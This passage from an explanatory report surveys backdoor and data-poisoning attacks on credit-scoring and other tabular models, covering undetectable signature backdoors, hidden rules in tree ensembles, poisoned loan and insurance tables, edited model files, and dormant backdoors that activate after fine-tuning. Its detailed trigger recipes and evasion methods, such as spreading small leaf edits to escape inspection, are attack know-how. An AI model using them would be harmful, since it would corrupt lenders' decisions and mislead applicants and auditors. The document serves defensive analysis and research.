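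A computer that scores 10,000 applications a second could try every possibility on one applicant in a little over an hour. If the lender rounds amounts to the nearest 100 before scoring, the search takes 39 seconds. An attacker could still use a shorter secret code, and a lender who suspects nothing might never look for it, but the proof would no longer guarantee that efficient tests can't find the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues mention that error-correcting codes could help a signature survive small changes to the input, but these codes take up even more room.

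Free text has enough space, since about 109 random letters can hold 512 bits. A long history of bank transactions probably does too. A loan officer would notice a paragraph of random letters in the "purpose" box, but an automated process might not. The black-box theorem is therefore a more realistic concern for models that take raw text or long histories than for models that score a short form.

Detection also depends on whether the lender has the file. A lender that can only query the model on the vendor's server is limited to black-box testing. A lender that receives the whole artifact can read it, and a signature check in the preprocessing or loading code would be conspicuous. In a neural network, the check can be built from weights. Goldwasser and colleagues design a four-layer version that looks more like a trained network, but they couldn't prove that it would escape inspection.

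Decision trees are poorly suited to calculations like checking a signature. A single tree needs more than a million leaves just to work out whether the number of "yes" values in 20 yes-or-no fields is odd or even. An attacker who wanted to add a signature check to a tree ensemble would probably have to put it in the surrounding code, where someone reading the code could find it.

The white-box theorems don't cover tree ensembles or logistic scorecards. Even for the networks they do cover, they guarantee that a backdoor is undetectable only as the number of inputs grows. In the cosine construction, the key might involve about the square root of the number of inputs, or eight columns out of 60. The underlying lattice problem then has about eight dimensions, which is small enough for a computer to solve.

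The theorems do not apply to every way of planting a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that a backdoor planted by poisoning the training data would leave traces. They still advise assuming that any classifier from an untrusted trainer may contain a backdoor, whatever the tests show.

### Hidden rules in tree ensembles

*Embedding and Extraction of Knowledge in Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Huang, Zhao and Huang, 2022) compares the work of planting a hidden rule in a tree ensemble with the work of recovering it. The paper considers rules that assign a fixed label whenever certain fields lie within certain ranges, such as "if the amount is 8,640, the term is 42 months and the purpose is home repair, approve." Planting such a rule takes polynomial time, because the editing algorithm has to change each path through a tree at most once.

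To recover a rule, their method examines joint paths, which are the combinations of routes that individual records take through all the trees. Given a set of suspicious joint paths, it must determine whether changing at most m fields of a known record could send that record down one of them. Huang and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete. A proposed answer to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but no known method finds an answer quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

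The proof translates 3-SAT, a standard puzzle, into a forest. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies every condition in a list of conditions such as "A or not B or C". Each condition becomes a small tree that votes yes when the condition holds. Nearly as many extra trees always vote no, so the majority is yes only if every condition holds. A fast way to find a record that the forest accepts would therefore be a fast way to solve the puzzle.

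The difficulty comes from the number of joint paths. A program can quickly check one joint path by counting the record's fields that fall outside the required ranges, so it can also check a short list of suspects quickly. But the proof uses every joint path that ends in a yes, and 100 trees with three yes leaves each can have up to 3^100 of them, or about 5 × 10^47.

NP-completeness also concerns only the hardest cases, whereas a signature scheme must be hard to break for nearly every key its owner might generate. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015) proves, also from 3-SAT, that merely finding an input that gets a chosen answer from a tree ensemble is NP-complete, but adds that ensembles from common training methods may be easy to fool in practice.

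In trials, Huang and colleagues' extraction method accurately recovered rules that they had edited into forests, though extraction took much longer than planting the rules. For trees that predict a continuous number, as credit models do, they conjecture without proof that exact recovery is impossible. So the theorem doesn't guarantee that a rule in a particular credit model will stay hidden, nor does it provide a method by which the lender is sure to find it.

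### Remedies that do not require detection

A lender that can't rely on finding a backdoor can try to prevent one or disable it without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse three ways to do this.

The bank can demand a mathematical proof that Snoogle ran the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, because doctoring them is enough to plant the white-box backdoors. The bank could supply the numbers, Snoogle could prove that it drew them properly, or several servers could generate them jointly, which works as long as at least one server is honest. Producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training. The proof also helps only when the supplier is renting out computing power. A supplier hired for its expertise chooses the algorithm too, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave that case unsolved.

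The bank can also try to disrupt the backdoor by training the delivered network further on its own data, but this usually fails against the signature version. The signature check outputs "no" on every application that the bank can produce, so further training leaves that part of the network unchanged.

Goldwasser and colleagues also show that an attacker can make any network immune to further training. The attacker combines three copies of the network and uses their majority vote as the output. Changing any one weight affects at most one copy, so the majority stays the same. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts each weight according to how a small change to it affects the output. Here such changes have no effect, so training leaves the weights as they were. A bank that found every weight unchanged after hours of training would have grounds for suspicion. Whether the white-box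 backdoors can survive further training is an open question. In a boosted tree ensemble, continued training normally adds new trees and leaves the old ones, including any tampered leaves, in place.

The remaining option is to score several copies of each application, each with different random noise added, and average the scores. For any model, even one built maliciously, if scores lie between −1 and 1 and the noise has standard deviation s, the averaged scores of two applications can differ by at most (e√2/s) times the distance between them. The noise makes the model less accurate. How much depends on how sharply the true risk changes between applicants, but the bank can measure the loss on its hold-out records.

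The guarantee is practical only against very small triggers. Suppose the bank wants to stop a trigger from moving the estimated default probability by more than 5 percentage points, and requested amounts have a standard deviation of 5,000. A trigger that changes the amount by 50 requires noise of about 0.4 standard deviations in every field. The trigger in the running example also changes the term from 48 months to 42. If terms have a standard deviation of 15 months, that change requires noise of about 15 standard deviations, which would hide all the information in the application. Less noise might work in practice, but the guarantee would no longer hold.

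Choudhary and colleagues likewise conclude that researchers should put more effort into neutralising backdoors without finding them, and they cite recent theoretical work on the idea. One method works when the true relationship between the fields and the score is close to a straight line. The lender scores two made-up applications in place of the real one, raising the amount and term by random steps in the first and lowering them by the same steps in the second. The average of the two scores equals the score the real application should have received, and neither made-up application contains the trigger. The method needs a model that is accurate on invented applicants, and it has no obvious equivalent for categories such as loan purpose. A lender whose data are that close to linear could instead fit its own scorecard.

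## Experiments with poisoned training tables

In Goldwasser and colleagues' proofs, the attacker runs the whole training process. An attacker who only supplies data can alter or add rows in a training table, but the lender's own staff then train the model, often with a method he doesn't know. Researchers have tested such attacks on public tables, and they usually work. They take anywhere from one poisoned row in a small health-insurance table to thousands in large tables. Many of the triggers rely on columns that an applicant couldn't fill in freely.

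### How a table differs from an image

*Tabdoor* (Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) explains why an attacker can't directly copy an image trigger, such as a sticker on a stop sign, into a table. The sticker is a small patch of neighbouring pixels, and every pixel of a greyscale image holds a number between 0 and 255, so the same bright value fits anywhere. The columns of a loan table have different types and scales, so the attacker has to pick a suitable value for each one. A value of 40,000 is a normal income but an impossible age, and it means nothing in a column of loan purposes.

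Mutually exclusive categories further restrict the triggers an attacker can use. Many models receive the loan purpose as a set of yes-or-no columns, one for each purpose (one-hot encoding). A genuine application has "yes" in exactly one of these columns. If a trigger put "yes" under both car purchase and home repair, a simple validity check would reject the record.

The order of a table's columns carries no information, so a model trained on the same table with its columns rearranged does just as well. A trigger in a table therefore can't be a shape, as it can in an image, where the arrangement of the pixels matters.

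Changing one influential column can reverse a prediction even in a clean tabular model, whereas changing a single pixel rarely affects an image classifier's output. A credit model should react strongly to a third missed payment, for example. This helps the attacker, because a column that can flip many decisions is weak evidence of tampering.

Researchers also have no agreed measure of how noticeable a change to a record is. Tajalli and colleagues suggest measuring both how close each column stays to its original value and how well the relations between columns are preserved. The relations probably matter more in lending, because a reviewer might accept an age of 19 or fifteen years with the same employer, but not both on the same form.

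Some image experiments are close to experiments on tables. Khan and Abusaqer turned each image into a row of 784 numbers and trained logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a random forest on the rows. None of these models uses information about which pixels are neighbours. The trigger was a white square covering nine pixels in a corner, and with 5% to 20% of the training images poisoned, it succeeded on 96.7% to 100% of test images. The corner is normally black in these images, so the trigger put values in nine columns that unpoisoned rows hardly ever contain. A logistic scorecard needs a special term to hold an in-bounds trigger, but it could presumably learn this kind without one, by giving a large weight to a value that only poisoned rows have.

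### Triggers in Lending Club loans

An early attack on loan data involved federated learning, in which several parties train one model and share updates to it instead of their records. In 2020, Chulin Xie and co-authors chose six columns that had little influence on the model and set each slightly above its highest genuine value. Each of three malicious participants planted only two of the six. Pleiter and colleagues adapted this attack to the more common case of a single training table.

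The researchers' loan table contains 588,892 loans from Lending Club, an American peer-to-peer lender, with 60 numerical and 8 categorical columns. About 78.5% of the original loans were good investments, so they discarded records at random to leave equal numbers of good and bad loans. Clean models classified 66% or 67% of the test loans correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. For comparison, the researchers used three other tables, which contained data on forest plots, data on particle collisions and artificial data.

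Pleiter and colleagues attacked three neural networks built for tables: TabNet, SAINT and FT-Transformer. These networks use attention, which lets the values in some columns determine how much others count. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) studies triggers hidden in the example rows that a pre-trained network receives at prediction time. It reports that Pleiter and colleagues also created a strong backdoor in XGBoost.

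The attacker in these experiments can read the training table and alter a small share of its rows, but doesn't know which model the victim will train. His simplest option is an out-of-bounds trigger, a value that no genuine record contains. Pleiter and colleagues calculated it for each column as

trigger = max + 0.1 × (max − min)

If requested amounts ran from 1,000 to 40,000, the trigger would be 43,900. In the attack's basic form, the attacker also labels every poisoned row with the target outcome, whatever its true outcome was.

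When the trigger was an out-of-bounds value in a single column, poisoning 3% of the training rows raised the attack success rate to nearly 100% in every model, even with the least effective column. With the most influential columns, 0.5% was enough in most cases. The researchers trained on 64% of each table, so in the loan data 0.5% is about 1,900 rows and 3% is about 11,300. The poisoned models' accuracy on clean data stayed very close to that of the clean models.

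Using two or three columns instead of one lowered the required poisoning rate only slightly. SAINT was the hardest model to attack, perhaps because it compares each row with others in the same batch and may treat a strange value as noise. When the researchers removed that comparison and repeated the test on the forest data, the attack succeeded more often.

Out-of-bounds triggers pose little threat to a lender that caps extreme values or checks its inputs. For example, an application form with a maximum of 40,000 won't accept 43,900. Anyone who inspects the training table can also find the outliers. Pleiter and colleagues therefore also tested in-bounds triggers.

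### In-bounds triggers and correctly labelled poison

For an in-bounds trigger, Pleiter and colleagues set three influential columns to their most frequent values, a combination that no record in their tables contained. The attack again reached nearly 100% success, but needed a poisoning rate of up to 3%. On the collision data, it needed up to 100 times as many poisoned rows as an out-of-bounds trigger.

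The extra rows are necessary because the model has to learn that the three values matter only together. Suppose the trigger is an amount of 10,000, a term of 36 months and debt consolidation as the purpose. Thousands of honest rows contain each of these values, some for repaid loans and others for defaults, which keeps the model from associating any one value with repayment. Honest rows don't contain out-of-bounds values, so they don't keep the model from associating such a value with repayment.

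The loan result is limited evidence about applicants because Lending Club sets all three columns, which were the loan grade, sub-grade and interest rate, and a borrower can't enter them on a form. The columns also depend on one another, since the sub-grade subdivides the grade and the rate largely follows from both. If they were unrelated, their most common values would probably occur together in at least a few of 589,000 loans. They never did, which suggests that the combination broke the platform's pricing rules. If so, a simple consistency check would find the poisoned rows.

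A mislabelled row can also reveal the attack, because its recorded outcome may not fit the rest of the record. Pleiter and colleagues tested a version that avoids this by adding the trigger only to rows that already have the target outcome, which in lending would be loans that borrowers repaid. The model still learns to associate the trigger with repayment, although every recorded outcome is true.

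This version achieved more than 90% success in most experiments and failed clearly only with SAINT on the forest data. On the same data, the attack on TabNet needed 121 correctly labelled rows, compared with 37 mislabelled ones. For the loan data, the researchers report that correct labels required twice the poisoning rate. However, in this part of the paper they measure the rate within the target class, which makes up half of the balanced loan table. If the comparison uses that measure, both kinds of label require about the same number of altered rows.

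These tests used a single out-of-bounds column, so they don't show how many rows an attacker would need when combining correct labels with an in-bounds trigger. That combination would probably be the hardest for a lender to notice.

### Whether the trigger needs an important column

Feature importance measures how much a model relies on each column. Xie and co-authors found that unimportant columns made better triggers. This would put lenders at risk, since an attacker could use minor fields that nobody watches. Pleiter and colleagues tested the finding on every numerical column, using tree models and TabNet to rank the columns by importance.

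They found the opposite in the collision data and in the artificial table, whose columns differed in importance but had similar distributions. In both, triggers in important columns had higher success rates. In the loan data, SAINT and FT-Transformer often learned triggers in less important columns more easily than in the most important ones, but the researchers found no clear relationship across all 60 numerical columns. They point out that Xie and co-authors had presented only two data points, both from the loan data.

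Columns with most values in a narrow range made more effective triggers than columns with evenly spread values, probably because a value outside the range stands out. The differences were large at very low poisoning rates. In the collision data, FT-Transformer learned one trigger from about 20 poisoned rows but failed to learn another when the poisoning rate was twenty times as high.

A lender therefore can't protect itself by checking only its most influential columns. An attacker who can poison 3% of the rows can use almost any numerical column, presumably including the requested amount. He doesn't need to use the bureau history, which he can't control. But this result comes from out-of-bounds values, so it doesn't show that an ordinary amount would work equally well.

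### Success rates that include the model's own errors

In the loan data, triggers had a noticeable "success rate" even with an unpoisoned model. Pleiter and colleagues attribute this to the binary outcome. An unpoisoned model with 70% accuracy misclassifies 30% of records, and with only two classes, every error on a record outside the target class counts as a success for the attacker.

The effect was strongest for the in-bounds trigger in the collision data. Clean models already assigned the target class to nearly 90% of triggered test rows, because the three common values happened to make that class more likely, so the backdoor could add only about 10 percentage points to the success rate. A lender that measured success only on rejected applicants would still have to subtract those whom a clean model would approve after the same change to correct for this fully.

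### Turning categories into numbers

Tajalli and colleagues published CatBack in November 2025 to remove a restriction of the earlier attacks, which had placed triggers only in numerical columns. Their method first turns each category into a number based on how often it occurs:

r = (c_max − c) / (c_max − 1)

Here c is the number of records in the category and c_max is the number in the most common one. Suppose 40,001 loans are for debt consolidation, 20,001 for cars, 10,001 for home repair and 1 for a wedding. The four purposes become 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If two categories are equally common, a small offset gives them different numbers, and a lookup table converts the numbers back into purposes.

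Converting categories such as "car" to numbers lets the attacker use gradients, which require numerical inputs because they measure how a slight increase in each input would change a neural network's output. The attacker can then use his own network to search for a single set of shifts, one for each column, that pushes many records towards the target outcome. The search keeps every value within its normal range and favours common values. He applies the shifts to some of the training rows, gives those rows the target outcome and converts the table back to its original form. The victim receives ordinary categories and can train any model on them.

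Because the trigger is a set of shifts, it produces different values in different applications. A lender that looked for identical amounts, terms and purposes among its defaults could miss it. However, the method doesn't confine the shifts to columns that an applicant controls. The search penalises the altered record's distance from the most common values in the table but not from the applicant's own values, so an unusual applicant might have to change a lot. Tajalli and colleagues illustrate how poisoning affects the frequency of categories with the race and family-relationship columns of a census table. An applicant can't truthfully choose either, and American lenders aren't allowed to use race at all.

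The attacker designs the shifts to change the output of a clean network, so some of them might work without any poisoning, as a universal adversarial change does. The main results begin at a poisoning rate of 1% and don't show how much of the attack's success comes from the backdoor.

### CatBack on XGBoost and on Google's service

Tajalli and colleagues ran their main tests on five tables, none of which contains loan data. The "Credit Card" table records card transactions, about 0.2% of which are fraudulent, and has no categorical columns. The table most like a bank's customer records is a marketing table of 11,162 people with 6 numerical and 9 categorical columns. The other three hold census, forest and collision data.

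Of the models the researchers attacked, XGBoost is the most relevant to lenders and the only tree ensemble. It has no gradients for the attack to use, so they used TabNet to find the shifts and then trained XGBoost on the resulting table. At a poisoning rate of 1%, or roughly 90 rows, the attack succeeded on 93.6% or 95.2% of the triggered bank-marketing records, depending on the target class. On the census table, it succeeded on at least 98.5%. XGBoost's clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on both tables.

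The success rate on card-fraud data is similarly high, at 99.9% for either target class. The figure for making fraud look genuine means little if the researchers triggered all the test transactions, because a clean model would already label about 99.8% of them genuine. The opposite attack is informative because a clean model would rarely label genuine transactions fraudulent. In lending, it corresponds to a trigger for rejection.

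Tajalli and colleagues compared their attack, CatBack, with two simpler ones. The first adapts the image attack by Gu and colleagues, writing fixed random values into about 8% of the columns, or roughly one column in the census table. The second is the in-bounds attack by Pleiter and colleagues. The table gives the success rates on XGBoost, in percent, with CatBack at a poisoning rate of 2%.

| Data | Fixed random values | Most common values (in-bounds) | CatBack's shifts |
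|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 99.98 | 18.61 | 99.51 |
| Bank marketing | 99.73 | 99.31 | 97.27 |
| Forest cover | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Card fraud | 100.00 | 99.97 | 99.97 |
| Particle collisions | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |

Tajalli and colleagues' conclusion that CatBack outperforms the earlier attacks holds for the neural networks on the census and bank tables, where its lead was often large. On XGBoost, the fixed random values matched or beat it on every table. An attacker who expects a lender to use a tree ensemble may therefore gain little in success rate from the more elaborate method. But a random value within the normal range can still be rare, which makes it easier for the lender to notice.

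The in-bounds attack may have failed on the census table because the most common values in a small table can easily occur together in unpoisoned rows, whose true outcomes then counteract the poisoned ones. Pleiter and colleagues had checked that their combinations never occurred. The success rate of 18.61% is about what one would expect if the trigger had no effect, since 24% of the people in the table belong to the target class. An in-bounds trigger seems to need a rare combination of values, and an attacker who hasn't seen the lender's data can only guess which combinations are rare.

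Tajalli and colleagues also uploaded their poisoned tables to Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for machine learning, which cleans the data and selects a model automatically. The attack succeeded on 97.0% of triggered records in the bank-marketing table, 98.1% in the census table and 100% in the other three. The service gave no warning, though the researchers don't claim that it includes a test for backdoors. A lender therefore can't expect a reputable training service to clean a poisoned table.

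Limited data weakened the attack on small tables. When the attacker had only 10% of the records, the attack's success rate on XGBoost fell to 82.7% for the bank marketing data and 95.4% for the census data, but it stayed above 99% for the large tables. To imitate a shift in the population, the researchers changed a quarter of the columns in the test set and in a quarter of the training rows, then retrained the models. The attack's success rate on TabNet fell to 19% for the census data and 24% for the forest data, but on SAINT it remained at 99% and 92%. A lender that retrains on changing data might remove a backdoor by accident, but it couldn't rely on this. The defences that both papers tried also had mixed results.

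### Two insurance models with opposite results

Kühlem, Otten and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT*, tested a simpler attack on insurance data. Most of them work at Debeka, a German insurer, but they used two public datasets. One is used to predict how much a health-insurance customer will claim, and the other to predict whether a car-insurance claim is fraudulent. They trained a neural network and a boosted tree ensemble on each dataset. They then added made-up rows to the training data instead of altering existing ones.

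Each added row contained a fixed pattern, such as a particular disease, city and occupation, and a falsely favourable outcome. The researchers first added the same row repeatedly. In a second series, they kept the pattern but varied most of the other fields. They measured success on 20 further records that had the pattern but otherwise differed from the added row.

The health models were trained on 11,123 rows. Adding one row, or 0.009% of the table, roughly halved the predicted claim for a customer identical to the one in that row. Predictions for the 20 varied customers also fell after only a few rows were added. This happened with all three patterns the researchers tried, and the models' average error on ordinary customers barely changed.

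The fraud models, with 12,335 training rows, were much harder to influence. It usually took at least 200 identical added rows, or 1.6% of the table, before the models classified even an exact copy of the added claim as honest. The most effective pattern included a car make, misspelled in the data, that appeared in only three training rows. With it, the neural network accepted the exact copy after 40 added rows but reliably accepted the varied claims only after more than 200. When the added rows varied, no pattern worked on the tree ensemble, even with 1,000 rows.

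Kühlem and colleagues offer several explanations for the difference. The health data have fewer columns, and some of the influential ones contain rare categories, so the training data provide little evidence against a false association. The health network was also far larger, with 52,291 adjustable parameters compared with 701 in the fraud network. But size explains only part of the difference. Shrinking the health network to 2,641 parameters didn't protect it, and shrinking the health tree ensemble helped only slightly. Enlarging the fraud network made it a little more vulnerable, while making the fraud tree ensemble much more complex made it drastically easier to attack.

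The researchers had also tuned the fraud models to miss as little fraud as possible. The tree ensemble flagged 47% of test claims as fraudulent, though only 6% of test claims were. During training, each fraudulent row counted about 60 times as much as an honest one, so 200 added rows labelled honest had the combined weight of about three fraudulent rows. A lender that gives extra weight to defaults might gain similar resistance to triggers that cause approval. By the same reasoning, a trigger that causes rejection would become easier to plant.

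The fraud trees' settings may be another reason. Each leaf had to contain at least 170 training rows, compared with 27 in the health model. Since each tree trained on a random 36% of the rows, the attacker would have needed about 470 copies to fill a leaf with copies alone. The more vulnerable, complex version required only 20 rows per leaf, but some other settings also differed. A high minimum could therefore be a simple precaution for a lender with few records. It would help less in a table as large as Lending Club's, where a poisoning rate of 0.5% amounts to about 1,900 rows.

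The two tests also defined success differently, since the health attack only had to lower a predicted amount, but the fraud attack had to move a claim across a fixed threshold. Credit scoring involves both, because the model estimates a number and the lender compares it with a cutoff. If the cutoff is 8%, an attack that halves the estimated default risk would get an applicant with a 12% estimate past it, but not one with a 19% estimate.

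### Fields that a customer can change

Kühlem and colleagues paid more attention than the other experimenters to what real customers could do. A health-insurance applicant might get away with reporting a slightly different weight, but a false age could invalidate the contract. For car insurance, an insurer can easily look up the car's weight. A pattern involving a city, a disease and an occupation works only for people who match all three or lie about them, so an attacker who wanted to sell the backdoor widely would probably have to plant several.

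For the fraud models, the researchers designed one pattern around the fields that a claimant could most easily influence. It worked less well than the pattern with the rare car make, and it failed completely when the added rows varied.

A loan applicant may have more freedom than an insurance customer, since she chooses the loan's amount, term and purpose. But none of these experiments measured how many rejected applicants an in-bounds trigger made only of those fields would get approved by a backdoored tree ensemble trained on loans. That test would come closest to a lender's situation, and researchers could run it on the Lending Club data.

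### Access to the training rows and the use of public data

All the attacks require the attacker to get rows into the training table. Pleiter and colleagues let the attacker read the training data and alter a small share of it, while Tajalli and colleagues give him the whole table in their main tests. Kühlem and colleagues consider access the biggest obstacle in practice, because insurers usually store such data securely. They think an insider could get access comparatively easily. They also mention that a dishonest broker or a poorly protected local branch could submit false cases that later become training data.

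A lender's records are harder to falsify in one respect, because the outcome comes from its own accounts. An outsider can submit a loan application with a trigger, but to add a row marked "repaid" he has to repay the loan or tamper with the accounts. If a lender trains on 10,000 loans and the attack needs a poisoning rate of 2%, the outsider would need 200 repaid loans, or 1.8 million in borrowing at 9,000 each. In a table the size of Lending Club's training set, the same rate would take about 7,500 repaid loans and 68 million in borrowing. A supplier who sells data to the lender can avoid this cost by editing the outcomes before delivery.

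Public tables also differ from the data a lender would use to decide on applications. Pleiter and colleagues kept only loans that Lending Club had accepted, and used information available to investors choosing among them, including the loan grade. In their XGBoost ranking of the columns, the grade accounted for 52% of the total importance. A lender deciding whether to grant a loan wouldn't yet have such a grade, unless an outside scoring service supplied one.

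Preprocessing can also remove a trigger. Kühlem and colleagues note that deleting duplicates would defeat an attack that adds identical rows. For their neural networks, they dropped columns that had little correlation with the outcome. One-hot encoding gives each city or occupation its own column, so this step could delete the one used in a trigger. An attacker who supplies data has to guess which fields will still affect the finished model, unless they can also query it to find out.

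## Experiments with altered and pre-trained model files

Someone with access to the finished model file can change its numbers directly, without poisoning any data or guessing which fields matter. How hard the change is to detect depends largely on how many numbers the file contains.

### Editing a scorecard

Suppose the attacker wants a scorecard to give a default probability (PD) of 5% to an applicant who should get 30%. The scorecard's total, z, is the log-odds of default, ln(PD / (1 − PD)). This is −0.85 at 30% and −2.94 at 5%, so the edit has to lower the total by about 2.1. On a card where 20 points double the odds of repayment, this is a change of about 60 points.

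The crudest edit subtracts 2.1 from the weight for one loan purpose, such as home repair. This lowers the estimated risk for every home-repair applicant, so one with a true default risk of 5% gets an estimate of 0.6%. If a hold-out test contains 1,000 home-repair loans with that average risk, the scorecard predicts about 6 defaults, but the lender finds 50.

The attacker could instead subtract 0.7 from each of the weights for the trigger's loan amount, loan term and purpose. That halves the estimated odds of default for anyone who has just one of the three values. At the rates assumed earlier, these people make up about 15% of all applicants, and they would default roughly twice as often as predicted. Only a separate weight for the combination confines the effect to triggered applications, and that weight would stand out in the list.

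### Editing a tree ensemble

A boosted ensemble of 500 trees, each six levels deep, can have 32,000 leaves. One added branch ending in a leaf worth −2.1 has the same effect as the scorecard's special term. If ordinary leaves rarely exceed 0.1 in either direction, sorting the leaf values would expose it. Sorting wouldn't help if the attacker spread the shift over many trees, as in the earlier example. Seventy leaves worth −0.03 each would add up to the same shift and make up only 0.2% of all leaves.

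The added branches may still leave traces in the structure. Isolating one exact amount, one exact term and one purpose takes up to five yes-or-no tests, so an edited path may be longer than the depth limit the supplier says it used. Training creates a leaf only where some training rows end up, so a lender that has the training table can run every row through the trees and list any leaves that stay empty. This check is based on reasoning, not a trial, and a lender that bought the model without its training data can't use it.

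*Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (Berthier, Sun and colleagues, 2021) presents EKiML, a free tool that can both plant rules in random forests and search for them. It plants a rule either by adding made-up examples before training or by editing the saved trees. To search, it turns the forest's paths into logical conditions and gives them to Z3, a program that looks for values satisfying many conditions at once. EKiML comes from the same research group as Huang and colleagues' work on how hard it is to recover hidden rules.

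The tutorial demonstrates EKiML on smartphone motion data, with 561 numbers per record and six activities to recognise. A random forest classifier is a different target from a boosted credit model because its trees vote. A planted rule has to change enough votes to alter the majority, whereas in a boosted ensemble a few leaves can shift the total. Berthier and colleagues also describe their tools as support for academic experiments and suggest running them in isolation from the user's other files, so a lender couldn't treat EKiML as a ready-made inspection service.

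### Adding and removing a backdoor by update

Boosted trees are hard to update because each tree corrects the errors of those before it, so changing an early tree disrupts all the later ones. Lenders therefore usually retrain the whole ensemble or append new trees. *Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree* (Lin, Chung and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to change the existing trees instead. When new rows arrive, the program re-examines every test in every tree. It keeps each test that is still among the best choices and regrows the part of the tree below any that is not. It then recalculates the leaf values. The same procedure can run in reverse to remove rows that the model has already learned.

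The researchers used a backdoor to check that the method really learns and forgets. They worked with four tables, two of handwritten digits, one of letters and one of forest plots. Adding triggered rows to a clean model raised the attack success rate to 100% on all four, while clean accuracy changed by less than 0.4 percentage points. Removing the same rows brought the success rate back down:

| Data | Clean model | After adding triggered rows | After removing them |
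|---|---|---|---|
| Optdigits (digits) | 8.9% | 100% | 9.7% |
| Pendigits (digits) | 4.0% | 100% | 5.6% |
| Letters | 1.4% | 100% | 3.5% |
| Forest plots | 47.8% | 100% | 51.7% |

The rate for forest plots is high even in the clean model, probably because the target class is common. A little of the effect seems to remain on every table after removal, although Lin and colleagues say the rates returned to the clean model's level.

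The removal worked because the researchers knew which rows to take out. A lender might know this if, for example, a data supplier admitted that one delivery was corrupt. Even then, the lender might as well retrain the model. The paper's timing tests included a credit table of 105,000 rows that was not part of the backdoor test. XGBoost trained from scratch on that table in 13 seconds, and LightGBM, a similar program, took 2 seconds.

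The part about adding matters more for a lender that receives updates from a vendor. The updated ensemble has as many trees as before, so counting trees doesn't reveal the change. Comparing the old and new versions leaf by leaf reveals changes, but a legitimate update also changes leaf values.

### Models that read bank transactions

Some financial models use a customer's sequence of payments as input instead of a single row of fields. In *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks*, Ermilova, Kovtun and colleagues (2024; first version 2023) attacked neural networks of this kind. The networks received only merchant codes, which record the type of business that took each payment. They predicted whether a customer would leave the bank, which of two age groups the customer belonged to, or whether the customer was married, but none predicted default.

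The trigger was one or two rare merchant codes at the end of the sequence. An applicant could presumably produce it with a couple of small purchases shortly before applying, which is easier than changing most of the fields used in other experiments. Common codes also worked, but took four or five purchases. On one dataset, a network that reads the payments in order responded only when the codes came last, so an unrelated purchase afterwards would have disabled the trigger.

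In the least visible version of the attack, the researchers took a clean network and changed only the numbers that represent two rare codes, 128 for each. Accuracy on clean data did not change. On the marital-status data, 82% to 86% of customers whose records contained the trigger got the wrong answer the attacker wanted. On the other two datasets, the figure ranged from 41% to 76%, depending on the network. The clean networks already gave wrong answers to between 36% and 45% of customers, so the weakest of these attacks had almost no effect.

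The other version gives the network three output layers, or heads. A detector head looks for the trigger. If it finds one, the model uses the poisoned head's answer, and otherwise it uses the clean head's. The detector was right at least 98.8% of the time, and the poisoned head gave the attacker's answer on 95% to 99.9% of triggered sequences. Ermilova and colleagues report identical clean-data figures, including error margins, for the churn and marital-status models, so one set may be a copying mistake.

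They also considered a bank that checks whether the installed model is still the one it approved. The bank scores a set of retained records and compares the answers with the approved model's. The edit to two merchant codes passes this test almost perfectly, because hardly any ordinary records contain those codes. The three-headed model does less well:

| Share of clean records with the same answer as the clean model | Churn | Age | Marital status |
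|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary poisoned model | 62% | 75% | 87% |
| Three-headed model | 81% | 71% | 89% |

The extra heads improved the match a lot on the churn data and barely on marital status, but made it worse on age. An untouched copy of the approved model would agree with it on every record, so even 89% agreement should alarm a bank that expects the same file. That figure would be less alarming if the bank expected a retrained version, since two clean networks also disagree on some records.

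A bank that kept the approved file can take the simpler step of comparing its weights with those of the file being checked. This would reveal the least visible attack as changes to the weights for exactly two merchant codes, and the three-headed model as a network with two extra output layers.

### Pre-trained networks that the buyer adapts

A lender may also fine-tune a pre-trained network, which means training it further on the lender's own records. Goldwasser and colleagues' signature backdoor usually survives fine-tuning, but a backdoor that the network learned during its original training may fade as the weights change.

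In *Dormant Backdoor* (AAAI 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues measured how fine-tuning affects backdoors in CLIP, a network that matches images with descriptions. They planted backdoors using one public image collection, then fine-tuned the network on five others. A backdoor triggered by a fixed patch, the kind Gu and colleagues introduced in 2017, lost much of its effect after fine-tuning. The attack that Li, Wang and colleagues designed started working only after fine-tuning.

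| Images used for fine-tuning | Fixed patch, before | Fixed patch, after | Dormant backdoor, before | Dormant backdoor, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 91.2% | 4.5% | 0.1% | 99.2% |
| Flowers | 99.5% | 20.6% | 0.1% | 99.2% |
| Food | 99.8% | 40.2% | 0.6% | 99.6% |
| Pets | 99.4% | 57.0% | 0.1% | 99.6% |
| Scenes | 97.9% | 63.6% | 0.2% | 99.7% |

Another attack in the comparison, designed for CLIP, still succeeded on 74% to 98% of images after fine-tuning. So a buyer can inherit an ordinary backdoor, and fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove it.

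To build the dormant version, the attacker imitates the buyer's fine-tuning by running a few steps on public images and observing the resulting weights. He then adjusts the starting weights and the trigger together so that the trigger works after fine-tuning, while penalising any difference between the starting network's outputs and those of a clean network. When Li and colleagues left out the imitation step, the trigger already worked on 85% of images before fine-tuning, which would have revealed the backdoor. With that step, the attack had a success rate of at least 94% under every fine-tuning variation they tried.

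*BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a related attack on buyers who don't change the weights. It targets visual prompt learning, in which the buyer trains only a border of pixels, called a prompt, that goes around each image and steers the frozen network towards a new task. The attacker alternates between learning such a prompt, as the buyer later will, and retraining the network so that a white square in the corner triggers the backdoor when combined with the prompt.

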